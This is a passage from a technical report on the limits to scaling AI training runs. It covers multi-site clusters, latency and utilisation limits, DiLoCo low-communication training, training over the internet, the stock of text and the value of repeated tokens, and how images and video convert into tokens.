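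Developers will probably delay splitting runs across sites for as long as they can. A network adds links that can fail and requires permits in several states, and a future training method might need more communication than long links allow. Epoch AI expects companies to make each site as large as possible and to use multi-site training mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts. It thinks power is unlikely to slow the growth of training much, since developers could combine many smaller sites if utilities refused to supply a huge one.

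### Limits that more sites do not remove

More sites provide more chips, but a larger run has to divide its work among more chips, which eventually makes them less efficient. Before a chip can multiply numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. In the time an H100 takes to move one byte, it can do about 300 multiply-add operations at 8-bit precision. Dividing the work can leave each chip with smaller matrices to multiply, and these are less efficient because halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. Below about 900 numbers a side, an H100 spends more time moving data than calculating. Communication between chips causes a similar problem.

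Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated the best way to divide training runs of different sizes among H100s and older chips. For dense models trained for three months, utilisation started to fall significantly at 1e28 to 2e28 FLOP. The baseline is ten times the upper end of that range.

A training run can exceed this limit, but utilisation then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times the compute therefore takes about 20 to 30 times as many chips. On these assumptions, the baseline run would need two to three times as many chips as it would at constant utilisation.

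Adding chips can't overcome the latency wall, because a model's layers have to run in sequence and each step takes some minimum time to start a calculation and pass on the result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate this minimum at about 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication. Under their simplifying assumptions, each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers needs at least 3.6 milliseconds per update.

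A compute-optimal model with 400 trillion parameters would train on 8,000 trillion tokens. In batches of 4 million tokens, that is 2 billion updates, which leaves about 4 milliseconds for each in a three-month run. A larger model would need more updates than the time allows, however many chips the developer had. The limit for training compute is about 2e31 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the general formula as:

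largest number of parameters = (training time × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

Greater distance between sites lowers the maximum compute of a training run. With batches of 4 million tokens, the 24-millisecond delay around the 4,800 km ring would by itself limit a three-month run to about 5e29 FLOP. Larger batches would raise this limit greatly. The 2024 report calculated that even an 11,000 km loop, with two trips around it per update, would allow 6e31 FLOP in 300 days if each batch had 60 million tokens.

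Under both the utilisation limit and the latency wall, the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size, so the estimates depend heavily on how fast batches can grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cautiously assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the model's size, and that greater model depth roughly cancels out the benefit. Using the formula from Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI found that utilisation doesn't start to fall until about 3e30 FLOP, well above the baseline. A rule from DeepSeek's researchers raises this point to 3e33 FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

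Mixture-of-experts models lose some of this benefit. In the simplified formulas, a model with 18 times as many total as active parameters has limits 18 times lower, unless its batches are also larger. DeepSeek V3 has about this sparsity, and its batches of 63 million tokens are 16 times the 4 million that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used. The larger batches raise the limits about 250-fold and the sparsity lowers them 18-fold, so the point where utilisation falls moves from 2e28 FLOP to about 3e29, just above the baseline. The formulas are accurate only to within an order of magnitude or two, so this is weak evidence that the baseline run would be efficient, but it is a reason not to treat 2e28 FLOP as a firm limit.

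Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers, although researchers know little about how much this would raise the loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that if latency fell to a tenth and every chip in the cluster had the fast connections now found only within a server, utilisation would hold steady for training runs of up to about 5e31 FLOP. But latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017. Cost is likely to stop developers sooner. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

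## Training methods that synchronise less often

The 10-gigawatt design needs a dedicated fibre ring because its sites exchange gradients every few seconds. If the sites could train independently for minutes or hours between exchanges, much slower connections would be enough. The best-tested method of this kind is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023 and has since adapted it to larger models, slower links and failing hardware.

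### How DiLoCo works

Each site starts a round with an identical copy of the model, called a replica, and its own share of the training data. It then trains alone for a fixed number of local steps, from a few dozen to several hundred, using a standard training algorithm called the inner optimiser. Each site then calculates how much its parameters changed during the round and sends that difference to the others. The sites average the differences, and a second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model. Every site copies the updated model and begins the next round.

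Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50 and three sites finish the round with 0.44, 0.40 and 0.48. It has fallen by 0.06 on average, so plain averaging would set the shared value to 0.44. DiLoCo's outer optimiser treats the 0.06 as a gradient and adds momentum, meaning it keeps a running total of past changes and moves the parameter partly in their direction. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it will probably end up below 0.44. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried several outer optimisers in *DiLoCo*, and plain averaging did clearly worse than momentum.

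Unlike exchanging gradients at every step, DiLoCo produces a different model than training at one site would, because after the first local step each site calculates gradients for a slightly different model. The final loss can therefore be higher or lower than with ordinary training.

### How much communication it saves

If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B were trained at two sites, each exchange between them would be 6.5 terabits at 16 bits per parameter. This would take 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each training step for such a model takes 26 seconds. Ordinary training would need an exchange after every step, leaving the chips idle about 96% of the time. With 100 local steps between exchanges, the sites would compute for 43 minutes and then wait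 for 11, so the chips would be busy 80% of the time.

Total traffic falls by a factor of 100, from an average of 249 gigabits per second to 2.5, but link capacity can't be cut by that much if the chips are to stay busy. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time takes 324 gigabits per second with ordinary training and 34 with DiLoCo, a saving of about tenfold. The saving is smaller because ordinary training can send some gradients while the chips are still calculating others, whereas the original DiLoCo stops computing and sends everything at once.

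In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this waiting with three changes. The sites exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule, which spreads out the traffic. They keep training while the data travels and merge the update when it arrives a few steps later. They also send each change as a 4-bit number. For the 405-billion-parameter model, this would cut average traffic to 0.6 gigabits per second. In their simulations, models of 1 billion to 100 billion parameters reached 95% utilisation with 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with 100 to 300 for ordinary training.

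These changes seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that two runs with 1.5 billion parameters became unstable and failed within about 900 steps when training continued during the exchange without splitting the model into parts. Compression also has a limit. A later Google experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model found that sending 4 bits instead of 16 raised the loss by 0.09%, but simple rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

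### What happens to the loss

Douillard, Feng and their colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters using eight replicas, each taking 500 local steps between synchronisations. Its loss was 2.71 nats, compared with 2.73 for an ordinary run that used the same amount of data in batches eight times the usual size. Batches that large are an inefficient way to train such a small model. An ordinary run that split the same data into eight times as many batches of the usual size reached a loss of 2.69, but took eight times as long.

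Charles and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. They did this at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 30 local steps per round. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters using settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with ordinary training.

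| Parameters | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

With eight replicas, the loss at 2.4 billion parameters is 1.1% higher than with ordinary training. Closing that gap would take about 25% more compute, according to the scaling law that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training. Longer rounds between synchronisations raise the loss a little further, though less so in larger models.

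The penalty shrinks as models grow, and the fitted laws imply that it eventually disappears, at around 4 billion parameters for four replicas. But runs with four replicas at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters still had a loss about 0.3% higher than ordinary training, so the penalty had stopped shrinking. The predicted settings may not have been the best ones. The laws also predict loss only to within a few percent, so they may be too imprecise to predict a difference of 0.3%. Two replicas did better, matching or slightly beating ordinary training in all three of the largest models.

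The outer optimiser improved training even with a single replica. It lowered the loss by 0.2% at 10 billion parameters, equivalent to using about 4% more compute. This small algorithmic improvement does not depend on the number of sites.

Douillard, Donchev and their colleagues tested the streaming version on models of up to 4 billion parameters and reported similar quality to ordinary training. They used only two replicas, so their result is weak evidence of how the method would perform across many sites.

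### Failures, old chips and spare capacity

In all these versions, every site has to finish its round before the shared model is updated. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, removes this requirement. Each replica sends parts of its model to a central program, which waits briefly, then merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more data. If one replica fails, the others keep training. When it recovers, it copies the current model from a working replica.

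The benefit grows with the number of chips. The researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. Ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure did useful work 58% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas did so 88% of the time. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%, but the 27% is for a system that can't continue with fewer chips.

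One failure per chip per year is about three times the rate that Meta measured on its 100,000-chip cluster. The 10-gigawatt design has three times as many chips as the simulated cluster, so at Meta's rate it would break down about as often. The simulation is therefore a reasonable guide to a run of that size, although the researchers had only about a thousand real chips. Meta's test showed that ordinary training can also become more tolerant of faults without giving up synchronisation.

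The researchers mostly compared models by their test scores rather than their loss. A 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text tests and 55.3% on image tests, against 67.8% and 56.2% with ordinary training. The comparison with the most compute used a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens. Across the comparisons, the text averages differed by no more than 0.3 points and the image averages by up to 0.9, with neither method consistently ahead. These scores can't rule out a penalty as large as the one Charles and colleagues found. In the researchers' tests, ten times the data raised a smaller model's text score by 6.7 points. At that rate, 25% more compute would add only about 0.6 points, and ordinary training runs with equal compute differed by nearly that much.

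Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas spread across the United States. According to Douillard, the links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all the replicas in one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as ordinary training over the same links. The paper calls the comparison with ordinary training "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth. Nvidia's run between Chicago and Virginia, which lost very little speed, is a better guide to how ordinary training performs over good links.

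Replicas that don't have to keep pace with each other can also run on chips that are slow or only sometimes available. In one test, Google combined two types of its TPU chips, with the slowest replicas about 18% behind the fastest. Waiting for every replica would have left 16% of the computing time unused. The decoupled version used all of it and reached similar scores. In another test, the number of replicas doubled for half of the computation, as if spare chips had become available at night. Training took 25% less time, the most that the extra chips could have saved. Ordinary training gained nothing, because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took too long.

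### Training over the public internet

If a few gigabits per second are enough, volunteers and small companies might be able to pool their chips and compete with the largest developers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek V3 with ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication of the original method, showed in 2024 that a group could train a small model across two continents and four countries.

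Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was trained at a much larger scale. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6e22 FLOP. The participants trained for 100 local steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging 8-bit updates. Judging by benchmark results, INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as a conventionally trained model from the same period that used a similar amount of compute, so the method doesn't seem to have made it much less capable.

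At the end of 2025, the largest completed pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. Besides INTELLECT-1, they included an 8-billion-parameter model by Pluralis Research and Consilience 40B by Nous Research. Pluralis took a different approach, splitting the model's layers between computers so that no participant needed enough memory for the whole model. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was still in training at the time. Its participants save bandwidth by sending only the largest changes to the model's weights, at low precision. A model of that size should have about 1.4 trillion training tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Training on them would take 6e23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

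Bandwidth probably won't stop these runs from growing. Epoch AI calculates that sending 4-bit updates and only a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1. Training this larger model compute-optimally would take 64 times the compute, since tokens grow along with parameters. Exchanging data during training could double the model size again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these techniques would allow a training run of about 1.5e25 FLOP, if they work as well in combination as they do separately.

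The compute used for internet training has grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with about 5x for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, in the middle of 2031. Epoch AI doubts that internet projects can find enough chips to sustain this growth. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, briefly reached 2.4e18 FLOP per second, which would give about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach around 3e27 FLOP, which is only 1.5% of the baseline run for 2030.

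Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase reduced efficiency by the same proportion, a network of 10,000 replicas would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to achieve the same result. Companies that can afford their own data centres therefore have little reason to train over the internet. Prime Intellect itself used a centralised cluster for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor model.

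Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because computers can generate answers independently, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. More than 800 machines helped train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, in this way, and generating answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, scattered chips will be able to do more of the work, but developers would still need to obtain those chips.

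### What this adds to the forecast

DiLoCo makes the baseline more likely to hold but hardly raises it, because the baseline already assumes that developers can train across many sites. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in the 10-gigawatt design, 100 local steps and 4-bit updates would cut average traffic to about 0.6 terabits per second. That is a ten-thousandth of the planned link's capacity and far less than the 400 terabits per second Microsoft has announced for its own network. The run could therefore still go ahead if permit delays held up the new fibre, or if batches proved too small for frequent exchanges.

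Synchronising less often saves little money, because the network in that design costs only about 0.3% as much as the buildings and chips. A method that wasted 1% of the compute would cost more than the whole network. For a developer who can get the fibre, DiLoCo is therefore worth using only if it matches ordinary training almost exactly, or if its other advantages outweigh the loss.

Tolerance of failures is the most valuable of these. Raising the share of useful time from 58% to 88% gives 1.5 times as much training from the same chips. But the baseline already assumes 40% utilisation even with millions of chips, so much of this gain would be needed just to reach that level.

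Using old and scattered chips could add some training compute beyond the baseline. If a company's computing power grows 2.5x a year, 40% of it is more than a year old. A run that would otherwise use only the other 60% could be up to 1.7 times larger if it used all of the company's chips. In practice the gain would be smaller, because older chips are often busy serving customers. It would also happen only once, because DiLoCo lets a developer use more of its chips but doesn't increase the world's supply.

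All of this relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest run for which Charles and colleagues compared losses used about 1.2e22 FLOP and at most four replicas. Google's largest test-score comparison used about 3e22 FLOP, and the baseline run would be around 7 million times larger than that. Applying these results to the baseline run assumes that the penalty doesn't grow with scale and that merging updates late remains stable in models thousands of times larger.

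The compute required also depends on the number of replicas. By Epoch AI's rule, training on 23 separate sites would take 1.8 times as much compute as training on one. The developer could avoid most of the extra compute by linking neighbouring sites with fast fibre, synchronising the sites within each group closely, and using DiLoCo only between groups. The experiments so far suggest no penalty with two groups.

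## How far text and repeated text can stretch

More chips and sites do not increase the supply of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the baseline run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on about 820 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets disclosed. The public web probably contains less than 820 trillion tokens, and most of it is poor quality.

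### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate and updated it in 2024. They start with the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine can find:

tokens = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

Google's index has about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about four bytes. Multiplying the central values gives 440 trillion tokens. Including the uncertainty in each value gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the number of pages.

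As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated how much people write. Internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and adding up past years gives about 3,100 trillion. This total includes posts and other text that search engines can't see, so it is an upper bound. Developers are unlikely to get much of the private text, because using it would violate people's privacy and because competing companies hold it.

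Much of the indexed web is spam, duplicates or boilerplate. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. They multiply the result by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. After both adjustments, Epoch AI puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

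The 300 trillion token estimate already includes repetition. If repetition accounts for a factor of three to five, there are only 60 trillion to 100 trillion unique tokens worth using. A forecaster who starts with 300 trillion and assumes four passes counts the repetition twice.

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying 10 million people to type eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year. That might double the amount of usable text, but the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

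### When developers will have used it

Training sets grew about 2.4x a year between 2010 and 2024. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection based on compute and found that the largest training set would match the usable stock of text in 2028. Their 80% interval is 2026 to 2032.

The trend has held so far. Llama 3 used about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4x a year would take that to 36 trillion in 2025. That year Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion for its Qwen 3 models and Meta disclosed 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At the same rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in the second half of 2027. But they would have passed 60 trillion to 100 trillion by the middle of 2026, so developers who kept to the trend have probably already run short of new text and started to repeat it. This is hard to confirm because several of the largest developers don't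 publish the size of their training sets.

These dates have changed before. In 2022, the same researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock fivefold, after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and papers. They raised it by another factor of two to five to account for training on the same text more than once.

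### How large a run the stock supports

The largest run that a given stock of text can support depends on how many tokens the developer wants for each active parameter:

largest run = 6 × tokens² ÷ tokens per active parameter

With 300 trillion tokens and the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 2.7e28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues give about 5e28, because they expect training sets to contain around 400 trillion tokens when their size catches up with the stock of text. Epoch AI's 2024 figure of 8e28 is the formula's result for a single pass over the whole indexed web. All three figures are well below 2e29.

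Many developers, including Meta, overtrain their models, which means training on more than 20 tokens per parameter, to make them cheaper to run. In Epoch AI's simple model of costs and revenue, overtraining by a factor of up to 100 can be profitable.

Sparse models also need more text, because their extra parameters use little compute, which leaves enough to train on more tokens. Measurements in *Parameters vs FLOPs* suggest that a model with one in eight of its parameters active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one in 32 active needs about six times as many. The table applies these factors to a dense-model ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

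| Tokens per active parameter | Type of model | Largest run on 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | When the 4.1x trend reaches it | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Dense, compute-optimal | 2.7e28 | Early 2029 | 820 trillion |
| 39 | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.4e28 | Autumn 2028 | 1,140 trillion |
| 100 | Dense, overtrained fivefold | 5.4e27 | Early 2028 | 1,830 trillion |
| 120 | Sparse, one in 8 active | 4.5e27 | Late 2027 | 2,000 trillion |
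| 240 | Sparse, one in 32 active | 2.3e27 | Mid-2027 | 2,830 trillion |

Developers would choose the higher ratios of tokens to parameters if text were plentiful. When it isn't, they can use fewer tokens per parameter and accept a model that is more expensive to run.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to measure how quickly text loses its value when a model sees it again. In their formula, each further pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before:

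effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The result replaces D in the Chinchilla law, and a similar correction applies to models that are very large relative to their data.

Suppose a developer has 100 trillion different tokens. After four passes, R is 3 and the formula gives 372 trillion effective tokens. The 300 trillion repeated tokens count as 272 trillion, so they are worth 91% as much as new ones. After 40 passes the model has processed 4,000 trillion tokens, but they count as only 1,490 trillion. The fourth pass adds 85 trillion effective tokens and the fortieth adds 8 trillion. However long training continues, the total can't exceed 1,600 trillion, or 16 times the original text.

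The result for four passes has good support. The largest model that Muennighoff and colleagues tested had 8.7 billion parameters, and its loss was only 0.5% higher with four passes over 44 billion tokens than with one pass over 178 billion. The result for 40 passes is much less reliable. In some of their runs with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training, and the formula predicted a much lower loss than the models reached. The formula can't predict such a rise because adding passes never increases the loss it gives.

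Adding Python code to make up for a shortage of ordinary text gave up to twice as many effective tokens, even when the tests involved only natural language.

### When repetition does harm

A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it. Its predictions for that text keep improving while its predictions for new text get worse, which is known as overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* models this by counting repeated tokens as new ones in the Chinchilla law and then adding a penalty. In its simplest version:

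penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a constant, so the penalty is higher for large models and small amounts of text. The researchers tested their full formula, which has more constants, by training the models that different formulas recommended. For 500 million different tokens and 2e19 FLOP, the Chinchilla law recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The three-pass model had the lowest loss, 0.14 nats below the ten-pass model and 0.09 below the seven-pass model.

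Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by comparing each run on repeated text with runs of the same model on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. After that, the value fell much faster than Muennighoff and colleagues had estimated. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth 50% of a new one after about 5.5 passes, compared with 86% under the older formula.

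Earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition, and Chai and Xiong suggest this is because the answer depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. When they kept the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the text grew in proportion to the model. A frontier developer that has already used most of the web is in the fixed-text situation.

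The baseline run would need about eight passes over 100 trillion tokens, and the estimated penalty for this repetition depends heavily on the formula. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, those passes are worth 670 trillion new tokens, and the loss is less than 0.001 nats higher than it would be with only new text. Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty of about 0.18 nats, assuming four bytes per token. That is three times the improvement the Chinchilla law predicts for scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B to the baseline run.

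The second prediction is probably much too high. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model with four passes, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts a penalty of about 0.03 nats, but the measured penalty was 0.5%, or 0.010 to 0.015 nats if the model's loss was between 2 and 3. Their main experiments used models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, and the baseline model would be about 100,000 times larger than the largest of these. Four passes seem fairly safe, but it's unclear whether eight are. Nobody has published a test at anything like the baseline model's scale.

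### Larger models instead of more text

A developer can also undertrain a model by making it larger while the text stays fixed, as in the earlier example with Llama's tokens. Epoch AI estimates that with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could match the gain from up to a further 100x of compute-optimal scaling. The corrected Chinchilla coefficients give a similar limit of about 56x.

With 2e29 FLOP and a single pass over 100 trillion tokens, the model would have 333 trillion parameters. Under the Chinchilla law, its reducible loss would be 0.020 nats, compared with 0.016 if text were unlimited and compute were split optimally between parameters and tokens. The shortage has the same effect as cutting compute to about 30% of the original amount, or to 15% with only 60 trillion tokens. That is a large reduction, but the run would still be far ahead of today's. The greater problem is that the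 model trained on 100 trillion tokens would be eight times larger than the compute-optimal one, and correspondingly more expensive to run.

It's also unclear whether the Chinchilla law holds for a model with three times as many parameters as training tokens. *Practical Scaling Laws* replaces it with a formula in which a model can be too large for its data:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

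L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. T is the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats, and D is the number excluding repeats. The first two terms of h shrink as the model gets larger and training gets longer. The third term represents overfitting and grows with model size. So for any fixed amount of text there is a best model size, beyond which the loss rises even with unlimited compute.

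The new formula predicted held-out runs better than five others in 16 of 18 comparisons. On Muennighoff and colleagues' data, its typical error for the runs that used the most compute was about 6%, compared with about 8% for their formula. The new formula doesn't make training more data-efficient, and an error of 6% is too large to distinguish results that differ by a few thousandths of a nat. The new experiments behind it used only about 6e18 FLOP in total, but the researchers also tested it on five published sets of language-model runs.

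### Training with little text and ample compute

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model could become with limited text and unlimited compute. Most of the experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted.

Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its training data. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The loss then kept falling as the models grew, and Kim and colleagues estimated that an infinitely large model would do as well as the standard method does with 2.29 times as much text. For the best model they trained, the figure was 2.09 times.

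Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. Models that start from different random values learn different things from the same text, so their errors partly cancel out. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each were as good as the standard method with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raised that figure to 5.17 times. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

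Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, argue that earlier formulas overstated the harm from repeating data. Those formulas came from experiments that used the same weight decay and learning rate for every model, although the best settings change with model size and the number of passes over the data. With 100 million tokens of training data and the settings from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, the loss began to rise once compute passed about 1e19 FLOP. When Baron and colleagues adjusted the settings and added ensembling, the loss kept falling, from a previous best of 3.35 nats to under 3.20 at 1e20 FLOP. So part of the harm from repetition comes from poor settings, which developers can change.

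An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, while a masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, using the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has new predictions to make on the same passage. With one pass, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary ones to reach the same loss. But Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that diffusion models could make about 100 passes before repeated text lost much of its value, and estimated R* at about 500 instead of 15. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model had made 500 passes and the best ordinary model 50.

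*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with more text. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary one when both trained on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total.

The advantage may have little to do with diffusion. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of it to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with similar random noise and weight decay. Ni and colleagues found that noise helped ordinary models but didn't close the gap. The ordinary models that Prabhudesai and colleagues trained were probably weaker than they could have been. Both of their model types used the standard weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found far too low for large models trained on little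 text.

| Method | Reported gain | Different tokens | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | 3.7x the effective tokens | 44 billion in the largest test | 8.7 billion |
| Strong weight decay | 2.29x (2.09x without extrapolation) | 200 million to 1.6 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Weight decay and ensembling | 5.17x (3.75x without extrapolation) | 200 million to 1.6 billion | Five of 1.4 billion |
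| Settings adjusted to each model, and ensembling | Over 0.15 nats; no data multiple given | 25 million to 400 million | 398 million |
| Diffusion | About 100 useful passes instead of 4 | 25 million to 100 million | 2.5 billion |
| Diffusion, on code | Overtook an ordinary model; no data multiple given | 10 billion | 1.7 billion |

These gains overlap, so a forecaster can't multiply them. The 2.29x gain, for example, is measured against a method that already repeats its data. If it carried over to the frontier, the usable stock of 300 trillion effective tokens would be worth nearly 700 trillion, not far from the 820 trillion that the baseline run needs. In Kim and colleagues' data, the multiple seems to stay about the same as the amount of text grows, but they tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and 100 trillion is about 60,000 times as many.

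The larger gains also require more spare compute than frontier developers will have. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble used roughly 1e20 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as one compute-optimal pass over the same 200 million tokens. The baseline run would have only about 70 times the compute of such a pass over 100 trillion tokens. Ensembling is therefore more useful in subjects with little text. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematics, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a single model trained on 73 billion.

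### Will growth slow after 2028?

Some forecasters expect a sharp slowdown after about 2028, because developers would run short of text and money at almost the same time. For text, they assume sparse models with one in 32 parameters active, trained on 240 tokens per active parameter. A run of 4e27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, half of which could come from five passes over 40 trillion. A run of 5e28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens, or 14 passes over 100 trillion, which is probably too many passes to work well.

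The computing power of the largest training system has been growing about 3.55x a year, and its cost about 2.35x. At that rate, a system for 2028 would cost around $140 billion, which a developer might still be able to raise. One for 2030 would cost $770 billion, which seems possible only if AI has become a far larger business by then. If spending levels off instead, compute will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, at about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take until about 2050, with almost no new text to train on.

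Critics of the argument think the slowdown would be milder. If chip production grows 1.3x a year and efficiency 1.2x, compute grows nearly 1.6x a year and the next 2,000-fold increase arrives by about 2045. Chip designers would also have to accept lower profits when demand stopped growing, which would cut costs, but only once. But chips have become cheaper partly because companies keep spending more on research. If sales stop growing, that spending may stop growing too, and prices would fall more slowly than 1.4x a year.

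There is also disagreement about how well repetition works on very large datasets. In a collection of 40 trillion tokens, most common facts appear thousands of times, so a second pass might add less than it does in small experiments. But other facts appear only a few times, and a second pass gives the model another chance to learn those.

The argument about text is weaker than the one about money. It assumes that developers will keep to the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters, but they could train a larger model on less text and lose perhaps two thirds to five sixths of the benefit of their compute. It also relies on a forecast of systems capable of 4e27 FLOP in 2026. Colossus 2 is now about that large, but the biggest known training run is still Grok 4's, at 5e26 FLOP. At that size, even the sparsest model in the table would need only about 140 trillion tokens, or two passes over 70 trillion.

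## What images, video and audio add

The baseline run would need about 820 trillion tokens, but the indexed web has only about 510 trillion tokens of text. Images, video and audio could fill the gap if models learn enough from them. Epoch AI's 2024 report included them in its range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens, so the baseline already counts them.

### Converting pictures and sound to tokens

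Epoch AI starts from about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet. It counts each image and each second of video as 22 tokens, which gives 440 trillion tokens, or roughly 400 trillion.

The figure of 22 comes from a tokeniser that compresses an image to 32 tokens. Image tokens usually come from a smaller vocabulary than text tokens, so each one carries less information. For example, a token from a vocabulary of 4,096 holds 12 bits, while one from a text vocabulary of about 131,000 holds 17. The 32 image tokens would then hold 384 bits, the same amount as 22.6 text tokens.

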